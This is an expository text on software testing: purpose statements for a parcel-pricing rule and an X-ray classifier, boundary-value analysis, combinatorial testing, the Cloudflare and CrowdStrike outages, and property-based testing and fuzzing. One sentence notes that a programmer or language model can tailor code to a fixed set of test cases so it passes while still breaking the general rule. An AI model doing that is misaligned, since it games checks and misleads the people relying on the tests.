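Clarifying a purpose is different from shrinking it to save a system. The shop clarifies its rule when it decides that 0.00 kg should get a price, because the original wording left that case doubtful. But if it discovers that the program charges 9 for exactly 2 kg and rewrites the rule to match, it has changed a decision it had already made. It may have good reasons, but the program still failed the test.

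### A statement for a chest X-ray classifier

The next statement is for an imaginary classifier, with illustrative figures.

- Use: the classifier examines each chest X-ray as it arrives and flags those that may show pneumonia, so that a radiologist reads them first. A radiologist still reads every X-ray.
- Operating range: emergency patients aged 18 or over at hospitals A, B, C and D. The images are front views of standing patients, from the two models of fixed scanner that these hospitals use.
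- Outside the range: the classifier gives no result, displays the reason and leaves the image in the ordinary queue.
- Tolerated error: at each hospital, the classifier misses at most 5 per cent of patients with pneumonia and flags at most 20 per cent of patients without it.
- Worst acceptable single failure: a patient with pneumonia waits up to four hours in the ordinary queue. The software must never remove an image from the queue.

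The two error rates have to be judged by how the classifier is used. A radiologist reads every image, so a miss causes a delay. If the hospitals later let the classifier send patients home without a radiologist's reading, the same miss could leave someone untreated, so even a classifier that had met its original limits would need a new statement and new tests.

Writing down the range of inputs also shows which patients the classifier doesn't cover. Patients too ill to stand are outside the range, and they may be the ones who most need a quick reading. The hospitals might accept this at first, but they should know it before they buy the classifier.

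The statement leaves open several questions that are harder than those about the parcel rule. It does not define who has pneumonia. Radiologists may disagree about a faint shadow, so the measured miss rate will depend on whose opinion becomes the label. The statement also does not limit the miss rate for groups of patients within a hospital. If a tenth of the pneumonia patients are over 80 and the classifier misses 1 per cent of the younger ones, it could miss 41 per cent of those over 80 and still average 5 per cent.

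It is also unclear how the classifier will detect that an image is outside the range. The image file may record the patient's age and the scanner model, possibly incorrectly, and it may not record the patient's posture. The statement does not exclude patients with pacemakers or images taken after an update to the scanner's software, so errors on those images count as failures even if the developer never considered them. The shop could fill the gaps in its parcel rule in an afternoon, but no list of conditions can cover everything that can differ between two X-rays, so the classifier also needs tests on data unlike its training data.

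### Standards and legal duties

Published guidance can help testers write these statements. In November 2025, the international standards bodies ISO and IEC published the first edition of a technical specification on testing AI systems. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 2* (2025) explains how to apply the existing ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119 software-testing standards to AI. It takes a risk-based approach, in which testers identify what could go wrong with the system and choose their methods accordingly. It covers tests of the data, the model and the finished system, and includes an example risk assessment in an annex. The focus on risk fits the idea of adequacy for purpose, because testers need to know what a system is for to assess the risk of an error.

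ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), is the closest match to the five-part statement for road vehicles. It covers dangers that arise when no component has broken down, for example when a camera system works as built but does not recognise an obstacle. It treats both gaps in the specification and poor performance as sources of danger, so a manufacturer cannot dismiss a hazard because the specification did not mention it. Manufacturers specify the function, set acceptance criteria for the remaining risk, and evaluate both known and unknown scenarios. The measures described include restricting the function and handing over control. The standard covers misuse that a manufacturer could reasonably foresee, but not deliberate abuse or cyberattacks. The 2022 edition is current, but ISO is revising it and began a study of a working draft on 3 July 2026.

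In the European Union, Article 15 of the AI Act will make some of this a legal duty for systems that the Act classes as high-risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, these systems must reach an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, perform consistently throughout their lifecycle, and be as resilient as possible to errors and faults in the system or its surroundings. In the instructions for use, providers must declare the level of accuracy and how they measured it, but the article does not require them to declare a level of robustness. It sets no minimum figures and prescribes no test. The Commission is to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods.

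The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law of 8 July 2026, acknowledges that the technical standards meant to help providers comply are late. It also postpones the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028.

Under the same law, an AI system can be classed as high-risk if it is a safety component, which depends partly on whether its intended purpose "as determined by the provider" is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property. Systems that serve only convenience or efficiency do not qualify as safety components. This keeps minor features out of the high-risk class, but it also gives providers a reason to describe a purpose narrowly from the start. An auditor should therefore compare the stated purpose with both the test results and how people actually use the system.

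## Choosing boundary, extreme and unusual inputs for a program

The parcel-price rule covers 3,000 valid weights and an unlimited number of invalid entries. A computer could quickly check all 3,000 weights if someone supplied the correct prices, but most programs have far too many possible inputs for that. Testers therefore pick a few inputs from each part of the input domain, many of them in places where programmers tend to make mistakes. The parcel rule is small enough to show how useful each kind of choice is.

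### Equivalence classes

Equivalence partitioning divides the input domain into classes that the specification treats in the same way. Hierons explains in *Avoiding Coincidental Correctness in Boundary Value Analysis* that if a program applies the wrong formula to a whole class, most inputs in that class will probably give wrong answers, so a few tests from the class, or even one, should find the fault.

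To find the classes, a tester goes through the statement of purpose and marks every point where the required result changes.

| Class | Required result | Ordinary value to test |
|---|---|---|
| Negative weights | Rejection | −3 |
| 0.01 to 2.00 kg | 5 | 1 |
| 2.01 to 10.00 kg | 9 | 5 |
| 10.01 to 30.00 kg | 15 | 20 |
| Over 30 kg | Rejection | 45 |
| Entries that are not numbers | Rejection | "heavy" |

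Suppose the programmer wrote "less than 10" where the rule has "at most 10". The tests at 1, 5 and 20 kg give the right prices of 5, 9 and 15. The only valid weight the program gets wrong is 10.00 kg, for which it charges 15 instead of 9. By the hit-chance formula, 100 random valid weights would include it with probability 1 − (2999/3000)¹⁰⁰, or about 3.3 per cent.

Hierons calls this kind of misplaced dividing line a domain fault. A computation fault, such as charging 8 for every parcel in the middle class, affects the whole class, so the test at 5 kg would find it.

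### On-points and off-points

Boundary-value analysis looks for domain faults by testing on both sides of each boundary. *Boundary testing*, a chapter of an online textbook, defines the on-point as the value that appears in the condition. The off-point is the closest value that gives the condition the opposite result. If a shop records weights in steps of 0.01, the condition "at most 10" has an on-point of 10.00 and an off-point of 10.01. With steps of 0.001, the off-point would be 10.001.

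The next table shows why a tester needs both points. Each row gives a condition a programmer might have written for the middle class, with wrong prices in bold.

| Condition in the program | Price at 5.00 kg | Price at 10.00 kg | Price at 10.01 kg |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most 10 (correct) | 9 | 9 | 15 |
| Less than 10 | 9 | **15** | 15 |
| At most 11 | 9 | 9 | **9** |
| Exactly 10 | **15** | 9 | 15 |

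The last slip passes at both points, though the test at 2.01 kg, the off-point of the neighbouring boundary, would also catch it. Some authors argue from cases like this that boundary tests make ordinary values unnecessary. *Boundary testing* more cautiously recommends concentrating on the boundaries when tests take a lot of time or money, but notes that an ordinary value can help someone who is still learning how the program behaves. For the parcel rule, the boundary tests are 2.00, 2.01, 10.00, 10.01, 30.00 and 30.01 kg, along with 0.01 and whatever the shop decides about 0.00. Adding the ordinary values takes so little effort here that there is no reason to leave them out.

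With two inputs, a boundary is usually a line, and one pair of tests may not be enough. Suppose the shop accepts a parcel only if its length plus its width is at most 100 cm, but the program checks whether the length plus twice the width is at most 150 cm. A parcel of 50 by 50 cm should pass and one of 51 by 50 cm should not, and the program gets both right because the correct and incorrect boundaries cross at 50 by 50. A parcel of 81 by 20 cm exposes the fault, because the program accepts it when it should reject it. Hierons therefore recommends testing several pairs spread along the boundary.

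Some boundaries do not appear as numbers in the specification. *Boundary testing* describes a program that fills a package with 5 kg and 1 kg chocolate bars, using the big bars first. The program passed a test from every class, but when it had three big bars and two small ones for a 17 kg package, it reported that there were not enough, even though those bars weigh exactly 17 kg. With three small bars available, it worked. To find this kind of boundary, a tester can start from an input in one class and change it a little at a time until it belongs to another. Here one small bar is too few and two are just enough, so those are the two cases to test.

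### Measuring where a program changes

A tester can also look for boundaries in the running program. Feldt and Dobslaw (2019), in *Towards Automated Boundary Value Testing with Program Derivatives and Search*, borrow an idea from calculus, where the derivative of a function measures how fast its value changes. For a program P and two inputs a and b, they divide the distance between the outputs by the distance between the inputs:

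Q(a, b) = d_out(P(a), P(b)) / d_in(a, b).

The program derivative at a is the value of Q when b is the closest other input. Most parcel weights have two equally close neighbours, 0.01 kg above and below, so calculating Q for each neighbouring pair is simpler. The results below use the difference in price as the output distance.

| Pair of weights | Correct program | Program with "less than 10" |
|---|---|---|
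| 2.00 and 2.01 kg | 4 / 0.01 = 400 | 400 |
| 5.00 and 5.01 kg | 0 | 0 |
| 9.99 and 10.00 kg | 0 | 6 / 0.01 = 600 |
| 10.00 and 10.01 kg | 600 | 0 |

Dobslaw and colleagues distinguish expected boundaries, which come from the specification or an analysis of it, from the actual boundaries in the implementation. In the faulty program, the expected boundary lies between 10.00 and 10.01 kg and the actual one between 9.99 and 10.00. A tester can find the actual boundary without knowing any correct price. But both programs have a jump of 600, so the tester needs the specification to tell which jump is in the right place.

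The measurement is most useful for finding boundaries nobody expected. Suppose an old discount is still in the code, charging 7 for parcels from 4.00 to 4.50 kg. Every boundary test based on the rule passes, and so does the ordinary test at 5 kg. A scan of neighbouring weights finds a jump of 200 between 3.99 and 4.00 kg and another between 4.50 and 4.51 kg, and the tester can ask why they are there.

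Subtraction does not work when one output is a price and the other an error message. Feldt and Dobslaw suggest a general distance based on how well a compression program can shrink two items together, which works for any outputs that a computer can write as text. Compression can be slow when a search needs many comparisons, so Dobslaw, Feldt and Gomes de Oliveira Neto (2022), in *Automated Black-Box Boundary Value Detection*, tried a measure that is much faster to compute, the difference in length between the printed outputs. On the parcel rule, it would detect the change from "9" to "15" but miss the change from "5" to "9", because "5" and "9" are both one character long. They acknowledge this weakness and suggest a finer measure for later stages of the search.

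The tool AutoBVA searches for pairs of similar inputs with very different outputs, groups pairs that resemble each other and presents them to a tester. On four programs, a measure that takes little computation and a broad sample of inputs were enough to find interesting candidates. This result is modest because a candidate only shows where the program's behaviour changes, and someone still has to decide whether it should change there.

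### Right answers for the wrong reason

An input can fall on the wrong side of a misplaced boundary and still produce the right output, which Hierons calls coincidental correctness. In his example, a company charges for water and electricity and takes 20 per cent off the electricity for customers who buy at least a certain amount of water. Suppose the threshold is 20 units and water costs 2 a unit. A tester checks the boundary with a customer who buys exactly 20 units of water and no electricity. The program gives the correct bill of 40 even if the programmer set the threshold at 25, because there is no electricity charge to discount.

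Hierons's remedy is to choose test pairs by the formulas as well as by their position. The two inputs should be close together on opposite sides of the boundary, and the two formulas should give different results for each input. In the example, this only requires that the customer buy some electricity. With 20 units of water and 100 of electricity, the correct bill is 48, and a program that omits the discount calculates 50.

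The difference must also remain after rounding. A customer who buys 0.01 units of electricity gets a discount of 0.0002, which disappears when the program rounds the bill to two decimal places. For programs that store numbers with limited precision, Hierons therefore adds the stricter condition that the two results must still differ as the computer represents them.

An experienced tester might notice the problem without a formal condition. Hierons expects his method to matter most when software generates the tests, since a generator that selects inputs only by their distance from the boundary can pick customers without electricity. The parcel rule can have the same problem, even though neighbouring classes have different prices. If the test account has free postage, the program charges nothing at 10.00 kg whichever class it chooses, and the test passes.

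### Extreme values and unusual types

Specifications usually describe ordinary inputs, and testers tend to follow specifications, so it helps to also use a list of unusual inputs. The table shows how such a list applies to the parcel shop.

| Kind | Example | Error it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | An order with no parcels in it | The program divides by the number of parcels, which is zero |
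| Missing | An order record with no weight field | The program assumes 0 kg and charges 5 |
| Zero | A scale that sends 0 when it has no reading | The program treats the failed reading as a very light parcel |
| Negative | −3 kg | The program checks only for weights over 30 and charges 5 |
| Duplicate | A customer presses "pay" twice | The shop charges for the same parcel twice |
| Not-a-number | The special value that many systems give for 0 divided by 0 | Comparisons such as "at most 10" are all false, so a program that ends with "otherwise charge 15" charges 15 |
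| Largest integer | 45,000 grams in a field that holds at most 32,767 | The number wraps round to −20,536, and the program charges 5 for a 45 kg parcel |
| Very long text | An address of 10,000 characters | The program cuts off the postcode or crashes |
| Other scripts | A name in Greek or Chinese | The program counts bytes instead of characters and cuts one in half |
| Leap day | A one-year guarantee that starts on 29 February 2028 | The program calculates an end date of 29 February 2029, which does not exist |
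| Wrong units | 4 pounds, entered as 4 | The program charges 9 for a parcel of 1.81 kg, which should cost 5 |

The last row also shows how easily coincidental correctness can hide an error. A tester who tried 5 instead of 4 would see nothing wrong, because 5 pounds is 2.27 kg and the price is 9 whether the program reads the entry as pounds or as kilograms.

Crashes are often easier to notice than wrong results that look plausible. *Automated Support for Unit Test Generation* (Fontes, Gay and colleagues, 2022) uses the example of a program that calculates body mass index, which is weight divided by the square of height. Its invalid-input tests try heights of 0 and −150 cm, both of which should produce an error. Without a check on the height, 0 causes a division by zero. The negative height is more dangerous, because squaring it removes the minus sign. A weight of 41 kg and a height of −150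 cm give an index of 18.2, the same as for a height of 150 cm, so the output shows no sign of the invalid input.

The Julia date library fails silently too. Dobslaw and colleagues took its latest official date, 31 December in the year 252,522,163,911,149, and added one to the year. The library reported no error but gave the day as 28 instead of 31. It did report an error for a day or month that was too large. A tester who tested only the day and month would have concluded that the library checks its limits, so each part of a compound input needs its own extreme values.

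An invalid-input test should normally contain only one invalid value. If an order has both a negative weight and an empty address, the program may reject it because of the address and never check the weight. The test would then pass even if the program mishandles negative weights.

No list of this kind is complete. *Boundary testing* includes a checklist by Langr, Hunt and Thomas that partly overlaps with this one and adds questions about order, outside dependencies and time. For the parcel shop, a tester might enter the parcels in a different order to see whether the total changes, or check what happens when the scale does not respond.

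### Combinations of inputs

Some faults appear only when several inputs have particular values at once. Kuhn, in *Combinatorial Testing*, describes an imaginary device that fails when its pressure is below 10 and its volume is above 300. A tester who varies one setting at a time from normal values would never find this fault. Trying every combination is rarely practical, since even ten yes-or-no options have 1,024 combinations.

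Pairwise testing is a compromise in which every value of each input appears at least once with every value of each other input. Suppose the parcel shop adds a choice of two destinations, optional insurance and an optional signature on delivery. These options have eight combinations, but four tests cover every pair of values.

| Test | Destination | Insurance | Signature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Home | Yes | Yes |
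| 2 | Home | No | No |
| 3 | Abroad | Yes | No |
| 4 | Abroad | No | Yes |

The saving grows quickly with the number of inputs. For ten yes-or-no options, six well-chosen tests cover every pair of values. But the four tests above miss a fault that affects only insured parcels sent abroad with a signature required. To be sure of finding it, a tester must cover every combination of three values, which here means running all eight tests.

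The number of input values testers need to combine depends on how many interact in real failures. Researchers at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) studied this using 15 years of medical-device recalls. Kuhn (2016) reports that 65 per cent of the faults involved a single factor and 96 per cent involved one or two. The most complex failure required four factors. One of its conditions was that 31 days had passed, according to LogiGear Magazine's *Combinatorial Software Testing*.

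Other software had more complex faults. Kuhn and Reilly (2002) estimated that tests covering every combination of four values would detect more than 95 per cent of the errors in a web browser and a web server. NIST summarises six studies in which the most complex failures involved between four and six interacting factors, and it now reports that it has not seen a failure involving more than six. NIST's tool ACTS can generate tests for every combination of two to six values.

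Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004), in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, argue that testing combinations of inputs can in effect be exhaustive. If no fault needs more than n inputs to trigger it, and the program's behaviour does not depend on complex sequences of events, testing every combination of n values is as good as testing everything. It is hard to verify that no fault needs more than n inputs. Failures that need seven or eight factors would be rare and difficult to explain, so they may be missing from recall records, and NIST itself calls the evidence from the six studies inconclusive. Pairwise testing alone looks risky. LogiGear Magazine cites estimates that it could identify from 50 to 97 per cent of faults, which is too wide a range to rely on when a failure could injure someone.

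Combination testing also covers only the values the tester supplies. If the weights on the list are 1, 5 and 20 kg, no combination of these with destinations and signatures will reveal that the program overcharges at 10.00 kg. It therefore makes sense to choose the boundary and unusual values before combining them.

### Evidence on effectiveness

Researchers have disagreed over whether dividing inputs into classes is worth the effort. Dobslaw and colleagues describe an early study by Hamlet and Taylor that found random testing more effective, and later work that challenged it.

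The parcel rule shows what may explain their doubts. If a tester picks one random weight from each of the three valid classes, the chance of hitting the fault at 10.00 kg is 1 in 800, or 0.125 per cent, because the middle class contains 800 weights. Three random picks from all 3,000 weights would have almost the same chance, 0.1 per cent. If the programmer had instead written "less than 30" for "at most 30", the program would wrongly reject 30.00 kg. That weight is one of 2,000 in its class, so the picks by class would find the fault only half as often as the random ones. Boundary tests find both faults every time, but dividing the inputs into classes helps little when the failure region is a tiny part of one class.

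Reid's study of a real software project fits this reasoning. Dobslaw and colleagues report that he compared boundary-value analysis with equivalence partitioning and random testing, and that boundary-value analysis was the best at finding faults. This result comes from one project and may not hold for all software. They also describe a later comparison by Hübner and colleagues, in which the most effective method took half its inputs from the boundaries and half from inside the classes. This is another reason to keep some ordinary values.

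Language models can now propose boundary values, with mixed results in one experiment. In *Boundary Value Test Input Generation Using Prompt Engineering with LLMs*, Guo, Li and Tsuchiya (2025) put faults into eight small programs by hand and asked OpenAI's GPT-4o for 50 test inputs for each. When they asked for boundary inputs, these detected about 78 per cent of the faults on average, compared with about 48 per cent for 50 random inputs. When they asked simply for "test inputs", the average was about 82 per cent, so mentioning boundaries brought no overall benefit. They observed that the model included some boundary values anyway. It did worst on an aircraft collision-avoidance program with 12 inputs, where its boundary inputs detected only about a third of the faults.

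These percentages are probably too high. Guo and colleagues counted a fault as detected if any input made the faulty program follow a different path through the code from the original. The count therefore includes cases of coincidental correctness, where the path differs but the output is still right. A tester would miss these cases, because they see only the output and have no correct original to compare with. GPT-4o is also an old model by now, so the result is weak evidence of what current models can do.

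### Cloudflare's outage of November 2025

Cloudflare routes traffic for many websites. On 18 November 2025, its network began returning error pages at about 11:20 UTC, and the main traffic did not flow normally again until 14:30. Prince (2025), in *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025*, traces the failure to a file used by the company's Bot Management system, which estimates whether each request comes from a person or a program. The file lists the features that a machine-learning model uses to make this estimate. The model used about 60 features, and the software set a limit of 200 so that it could reserve memory in advance.

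Cloudflare engineers changed the permissions on a database. The query that produced the feature file had always returned columns from one part of the database, but after the change it also returned duplicates from another part. The file grew past 200 features. The newer version of Cloudflare's routing software did not handle the resulting error and stopped with an error page. The older version kept running but gave all traffic a bot score of zero, so customers who blocked bots turned away many real visitors.

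The missing test was a boundary test of the size limit, with one file of 200 features and another of 201. The tester also needed to state the expected result in advance, for instance that the software should reject the larger file and continue with the last good one. This test would have exposed the fault in the newer version immediately. To find it in the older version, the tester would have had to check the scores as well as look for crashes.

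A tester might also have tried a file with duplicate rows, a standard unusual input, but copying each of 60 rows once gives only 120, which is below the limit and might have caused no error. Running the real query once after the permission change was not a reliable test either, because it could easily have produced a good file. The system produced a new file every five minutes, and at first the file was bad only when the query ran on a part of the database that engineers had already updated. For the same reason, the network kept recovering and failing again, and the engineers initially suspected an attack.

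Whoever set the limit knew that it was 200, so a tester could have derived the right test from that number before the failure, without foreseeing anything about permissions. One likely obstacle is that people trust files their own systems produce. Prince's remedies include treating such files with the same suspicion as input from users.

### CrowdStrike's failure of July 2024

CrowdStrike's Falcon software watches Windows computers for signs of attack and frequently receives files of new detection rules. On 19 July 2024, one of these files made more than 8 million machines restart repeatedly, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that one type of rule was defined with 21 fields, but the code on each computer supplied only 20 values to compare with them.

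The mismatch had been there since February. It did no harm at first because every rule of this type had a wildcard, which matches any value, in the 21st field, so the software did not need to read the value there. One of the rules released on 19 July had a specific criterion in that field, so the software tried to read a 21st value from a list of 20, went past the end of the list and crashed the computer. The crash data CrowdStrike published fits this account. It contains 20 valid entries followed by a value that does not point to usable memory.

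CrowdStrike's automated tests of this type of rule used a fixed set of 12 cases chosen to represent normal use, but all 12 had a wildcard in the 21st field. As with the customer who buys no electricity, the program was wrong but the input made the error irrelevant. A separate program checked each new rule before release, but it was written on the assumption that the computers would supply 21 values, so it approved the rule that caused the crash.

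Testing a rule with a specific criterion in the 21st field on the software that customers use would have exposed the fault. CrowdStrike lists the lack of this test among the causes. A tester could have found the fault without suspecting the 21st field by giving each field a specific criterion in turn, with wildcards in the others. This takes 21 tests, and the last field is a natural boundary to try first. The value in a single field was enough to cause the crash, so testing combinations of settings was unnecessary. CrowdStrike now requires a test of this kind for every field of every rule type and has added checks that the number of values matches the definition.

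Both companies also decided to release such files in stages. CrowdStrike sends new rules to a small group of computers before the rest, and Cloudflare built a system called Snapstone that releases configuration files gradually and withdraws them automatically if problems appear. Staged release would have limited the damage in both cases, but the first machines to receive a bad file can still fail.

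## Generating inputs automatically to break a stated property

CrowdStrike tested its rules with 12 fixed cases, all with a wildcard in the field that later caused the crash. A computer can produce hundreds of varied cases quickly, but nobody has time to work out the right output for each one. Property-based testing avoids this problem by checking a property, a statement that should hold for every input in a stated set. For example, no item in the output of a sorting program should be smaller than the item before it. The tester writes the property and a generator, which produces random inputs from the set. Software then searches for a counterexample, an input that breaks the property.

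*QuickCheck* (Claessen and Hughes, 2000) presented a tool of this kind for the programming language Haskell. Programmers wrote properties as ordinary Haskell functions and could define their own generators. In 2015, David MacIver released Hypothesis, now the most widely used such library for Python. *Hypothesis-awkward* (2026) points out that nobody can tailor the code to the inputs, because they do not exist until the test runs. With a fixed set of cases, a programmer or a language model can keep adjusting the code until it passes those cases, even though it still violates the general rule.

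### From a failing input to the smallest one

Quicksort sorts a list by picking one item as the pivot, putting smaller items before it and larger items after it, and then sorting each group the same way. *PBT-Bench* (Jing, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a faulty version that uses the first item as the pivot and, from the rest of the list, keeps only items smaller or larger than it. This drops any other copy of the pivot, so the list 3, 1, 3, 2 comes back as 1, 2, 3.

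Two equal items always go into the same group until one becomes the pivot and the program drops the other. The failure region is therefore every list that contains a repeated item. The test in *PBT-Bench* generates lists of integers and checks that the output is in order and contains the same items as the input, each the same number of times. Only the second check can expose this fault, because the output is always in order.

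Increment's *In praise of property-based testing* (2019), an essay by MacIver, describes what Hypothesis does when it runs a test:

1. It looks for a failing input saved from an earlier run.
2. If there is none, it generates new inputs until one fails or it reaches a limit, which is 100 by default.
3. If no input fails, the test passes.
4. If one fails, it looks for a simpler input that causes the same failure. This step is called shrinking.
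5. It reports the simplest failing input it found.

Shrinking is a series of small experiments. The table shows one possible series for the faulty quicksort, although Hypothesis may try the changes in another order.

| Change tried | List | Output | Does it still fail? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3, 1, 3, 2 | 1, 2, 3 | Yes |
| Remove the first 3 | 1, 3, 2 | 1, 2, 3 | No, so put it back |
| Remove the 1 | 3, 3, 2 | 2, 3 | Yes |
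| Remove the 2 | 3, 3 | 3 | Yes |
| Remove a 3 | 3 | 3 | No, so put it back |
| Replace one 3 with 0 | 0, 3 | 0, 3 | No, so undo it |
| Replace both with 0 | 0, 0 | 0 | Yes |

The result is the list 0, 0. No shorter list can fail, because a repeat needs two items. A programmer who sees this list will probably suspect repeated items at once, which would be much harder with a random list of 40 large numbers.

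A tool that shrinks inputs by editing them directly can easily produce an invalid one. For instance, if the generator makes only lists of even length, removing one item breaks that condition, and the simpler list may fail for an irrelevant reason. Hypothesis avoids this by simplifying the random choices the generator made and running the generator again (MacIver and Donaldson, 2020, *Test-Case Reduction via Test-Case Generation*). Every simplified input comes from the generator, so it meets the same conditions as the original.

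Shrinking can also reveal a boundary that the tester did not know about. MacIver describes a test of Argon2, a password-hashing library, that hashed a random password under random settings and checked that the password still verified against the hash. Hypothesis reported a failure in which every setting had its smallest allowed value except the hash length, which was 513. The underlying code had a fixed-size buffer, and lengths above 512 overran it. This limit was undocumented, and 513 is what boundary-value analysis calls its off-point.

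### Choosing a property that is strong enough

The faulty quicksort satisfies several reasonable-looking properties of a sorting program.

| Kind of property | Property | Does the faulty quicksort break it? |
|---|---|---|
| Invariant | The output is in order | No |
| Invariant | The output has the same items as the input, each the same number of times | Yes, on 0, 0 |
| Comparison with a reference | The output matches that of Python's own sorting function | Yes, on 0, 0 |
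| Metamorphic relation | Reversing the input does not change the output | No |
| Metamorphic relation | Adding an item to the input makes the output one item longer | Yes, when the input is 0 and the added item is another 0 |
| Repetition | Sorting the output again does not change it | No |

A tester could run a million lists against any of the three properties marked "no" without finding the fault. *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing* (Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues) illustrates the technique with a test that the faulty quicksort would pass, because the test checks only the order of the sorted list.

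Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Superficial Tests*, describe this weakness with sets. Let S be the set of all correct pairs of input and output, and let A₁ be the set of pairs that a property accepts. A valid property accepts every correct pair, so A₁ contains S, but it may also accept many wrong ones. Adding another valid property, which accepts the set A₂, can only narrow what passes:

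S ⊆ A₁ ∩ A₂ ⊆ A₁.

When a program sorts numbers, its output should be in order and contain the same items as the input. Only the correct output satisfies both properties. Neither is enough alone, because a program that always returns 0, 1, 2 and so on satisfies the first, and one that reverses the list satisfies the second. Few programs have simple properties that define correctness this completely, so testers usually have to accept properties that some wrong outputs also satisfy.

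Another common property is the round trip, in which applying an operation and then its inverse should return the original value. MacIver wrote random dates and times in a standard text format and read them back with dateutil, a Python date library. It misread five seconds past midnight on 1 January in the year 5 as 1 May in the year 1. This fault appears only when the year equals the number of seconds, so a person choosing dates by hand would be very unlikely to find it.

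A round-trip test cannot detect an error that the inverse operation cancels. Suppose the parcel shop's file is supposed to store weights in kilograms, but the program converts them to pounds when it saves them and back when it loads them. Every weight comes back unchanged, but a courier who reads the file gets the wrong figures. The tester can catch this by also saving a few known weights and checking the figures in the file.

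Comparison with a reference is often the strongest option if a trustworthy reference exists. *Property-based testing in Python* (de Oliveira, Corgozinho and colleagues, 2026) classified a sample of 367 real tests and found that this kind was the most common, at 30 per cent. The comparison misses any mistake that both programs share, and it can raise false alarms when the specification allows several right answers. For example, two correct programs that sort customers by age may put customers of the same age in different orders.

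Before relying on a property, a tester can try to write a simple, incorrect program that satisfies it. Li and colleagues automated this with two language-model agents. One writes a property, and the other tries to write an incorrect program that satisfies it. If the second agent succeeds, the property needs strengthening. They evaluated the resulting tests on mutants, which are copies of a program with one small deliberate change. Without the search for incorrect programs, the share of mutants detected was 7.5 to 11.6 percentage points lower, depending on the language model.

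Li and colleagues' comparison of their system with Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code also shows that a property can be correct but too general. In a sample of 20 tests from each system, all of Claude Code's were valid, compared with 19 of theirs. But Claude Code's tests detected 71 per cent of the mutants, while tests from the best version of their system detected 78 per cent.

### Fuzzing

Fuzzing also runs a program on large numbers of generated inputs, but the only property it usually needs is that the program does not crash or hang. A coverage-guided fuzzer starts from a few sample inputs, changes them at random and records which parts of the code each new input reaches. It keeps the inputs that reach new code and changes those further.

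This feedback helps most when a program makes a series of checks before doing its main work. Suppose a program accepts a file only if its first four bytes have particular values, and checks them one at a time. Four random bytes are all correct about once in 4.3 billion attempts. A fuzzer that randomly changes one of the four bytes at a time, and always continues from the input that passed the most checks, needs on average 4 × 256 = 1,024 attempts for each byte, or about 4,100 in total.

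Fuzzing is easy to start because the tester does not have to think of a property. However, it would not find the fault in the quicksort, which never crashes. Coverage would not help either, because the short list 2, 1, 3 already runs every line of the program, and the fault is a missing case that has no line to reach. A fuzzer that checked only for crashes might have found the Cloudflare fault in the newer routing software, but not in the older version, which kept running and gave every visitor a score of zero.

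Property-based testing and fuzzing overlap. A property test can check only for crashes, and MacIver recommends such tests as easy to write and surprisingly productive. One of his tests fed random bytes to a library that guesses whether a file contains text, and exposed a wrong assumption about another library. *MUTAGEN* applies a fuzzing method to property-based testing, using records of which code has run to guide the search for inputs that break a property.

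### Designing the generator

Even a strong property can't reveal a fault if the generator never produces an input that breaks the property. The hit-chance formula, 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, gives the probability that at least one of n independently generated inputs triggers the fault, where p is the share of generated inputs that trigger it.

| Share of generated inputs that trigger the fault | 100 inputs | 200 inputs | 10,000 inputs |
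|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 39% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.01% | 1% | 2% | 63% |

The formula is only a guide for Hypothesis, because the library varies how it chooses values and does not draw them independently. The Hypothesis documentation warns that the default of 100 inputs may miss uncommon bugs. The default suits tests that programmers run many times a day. For a test run only once, the documentation says tens of thousands of inputs is reasonable, and it reports finding new bugs in the algebra library SymPy after several million.

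Changing the generator can do far more than adding inputs. Suppose a tester of the faulty quicksort generates lists of five numbers, each equally likely to be anything from 1 to 1,000,000. Only about one list in 100,000 contains a repeat, so 200 lists find the fault with a probability of about 0.2 per cent. If the numbers range from 0 to 9 instead, the share of lists with a repeat is

1 − (10 × 9 × 8 × 7 × 6) / 10⁵ ≈ 70%,

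and two lists are enough to find the fault with a probability of 91 per cent. The narrower range looks like a weaker test, but it concentrates the inputs where this kind of fault lies. A tester could use both ranges, since large numbers can expose other faults.

Testers often restrict a generator by discarding unsuitable inputs, which works well when few inputs are unsuitable. For example, the Argon2 test discards settings that give each thread too little memory, which would be only about 2 per cent of combinations if all were equally likely. Discarding works badly when nearly all inputs are unsuitable. A random list of ten different numbers is in ascending order about once in 3.6 million times, so a tester who needs sorted lists should generate any list and sort it.

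Discarding inputs can also remove the ones that would expose a fault. Someone testing the quicksort might find repeated items a nuisance and generate only lists without them, but then no number of inputs would expose the fault. The generator should keep any input that the specification allows unless another test covers it.

Generators are also where programmers most often ask for help. De Oliveira and colleagues found that 37 per cent of 213 questions about Hypothesis on the programming forum Stack Overflow concerned generating data. Two precautions catch many mistakes:

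- Count what the generator produces. Claessen and Hughes built functions into QuickCheck for observing the distribution of the test data. For the quicksort, it would be worth counting how many lists are empty, contain a repeat or are already sorted.
- Add known boundary values by hand. Hypothesis always runs inputs that the tester lists explicitly before it generates any, according to its *API Reference*. A tester of the parcel-price rule can list 10.00 and 10.01 kg and leave the other weights to the generator.

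### Comparing property tests with unit tests

The most cited figure for the value of property tests comes from *An Empirical Evaluation of Property-Based Testing in Python* (Ravi and Coblenz, 2025). They collected 426 Python programs that use the Hypothesis library and measured how well the test suites of 40 projects detected mutants, which are copies of a program with small deliberate errors. The average property test detected about 50 times as many mutants as the average unit test, which typically checks one small piece of code on inputs that the programmer chose.

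Part of this advantage is real and comes from trying many inputs. *Teralizer* (2025) gives the example of a function that returns the absolute value of a number, with a unit test that checks only 0. If a mutant changes the condition "x is at least 0" to "x equals 0", the unit test still passes. A property test that also tries positive numbers detects the mutant, because the mutant returns −5 for 5.

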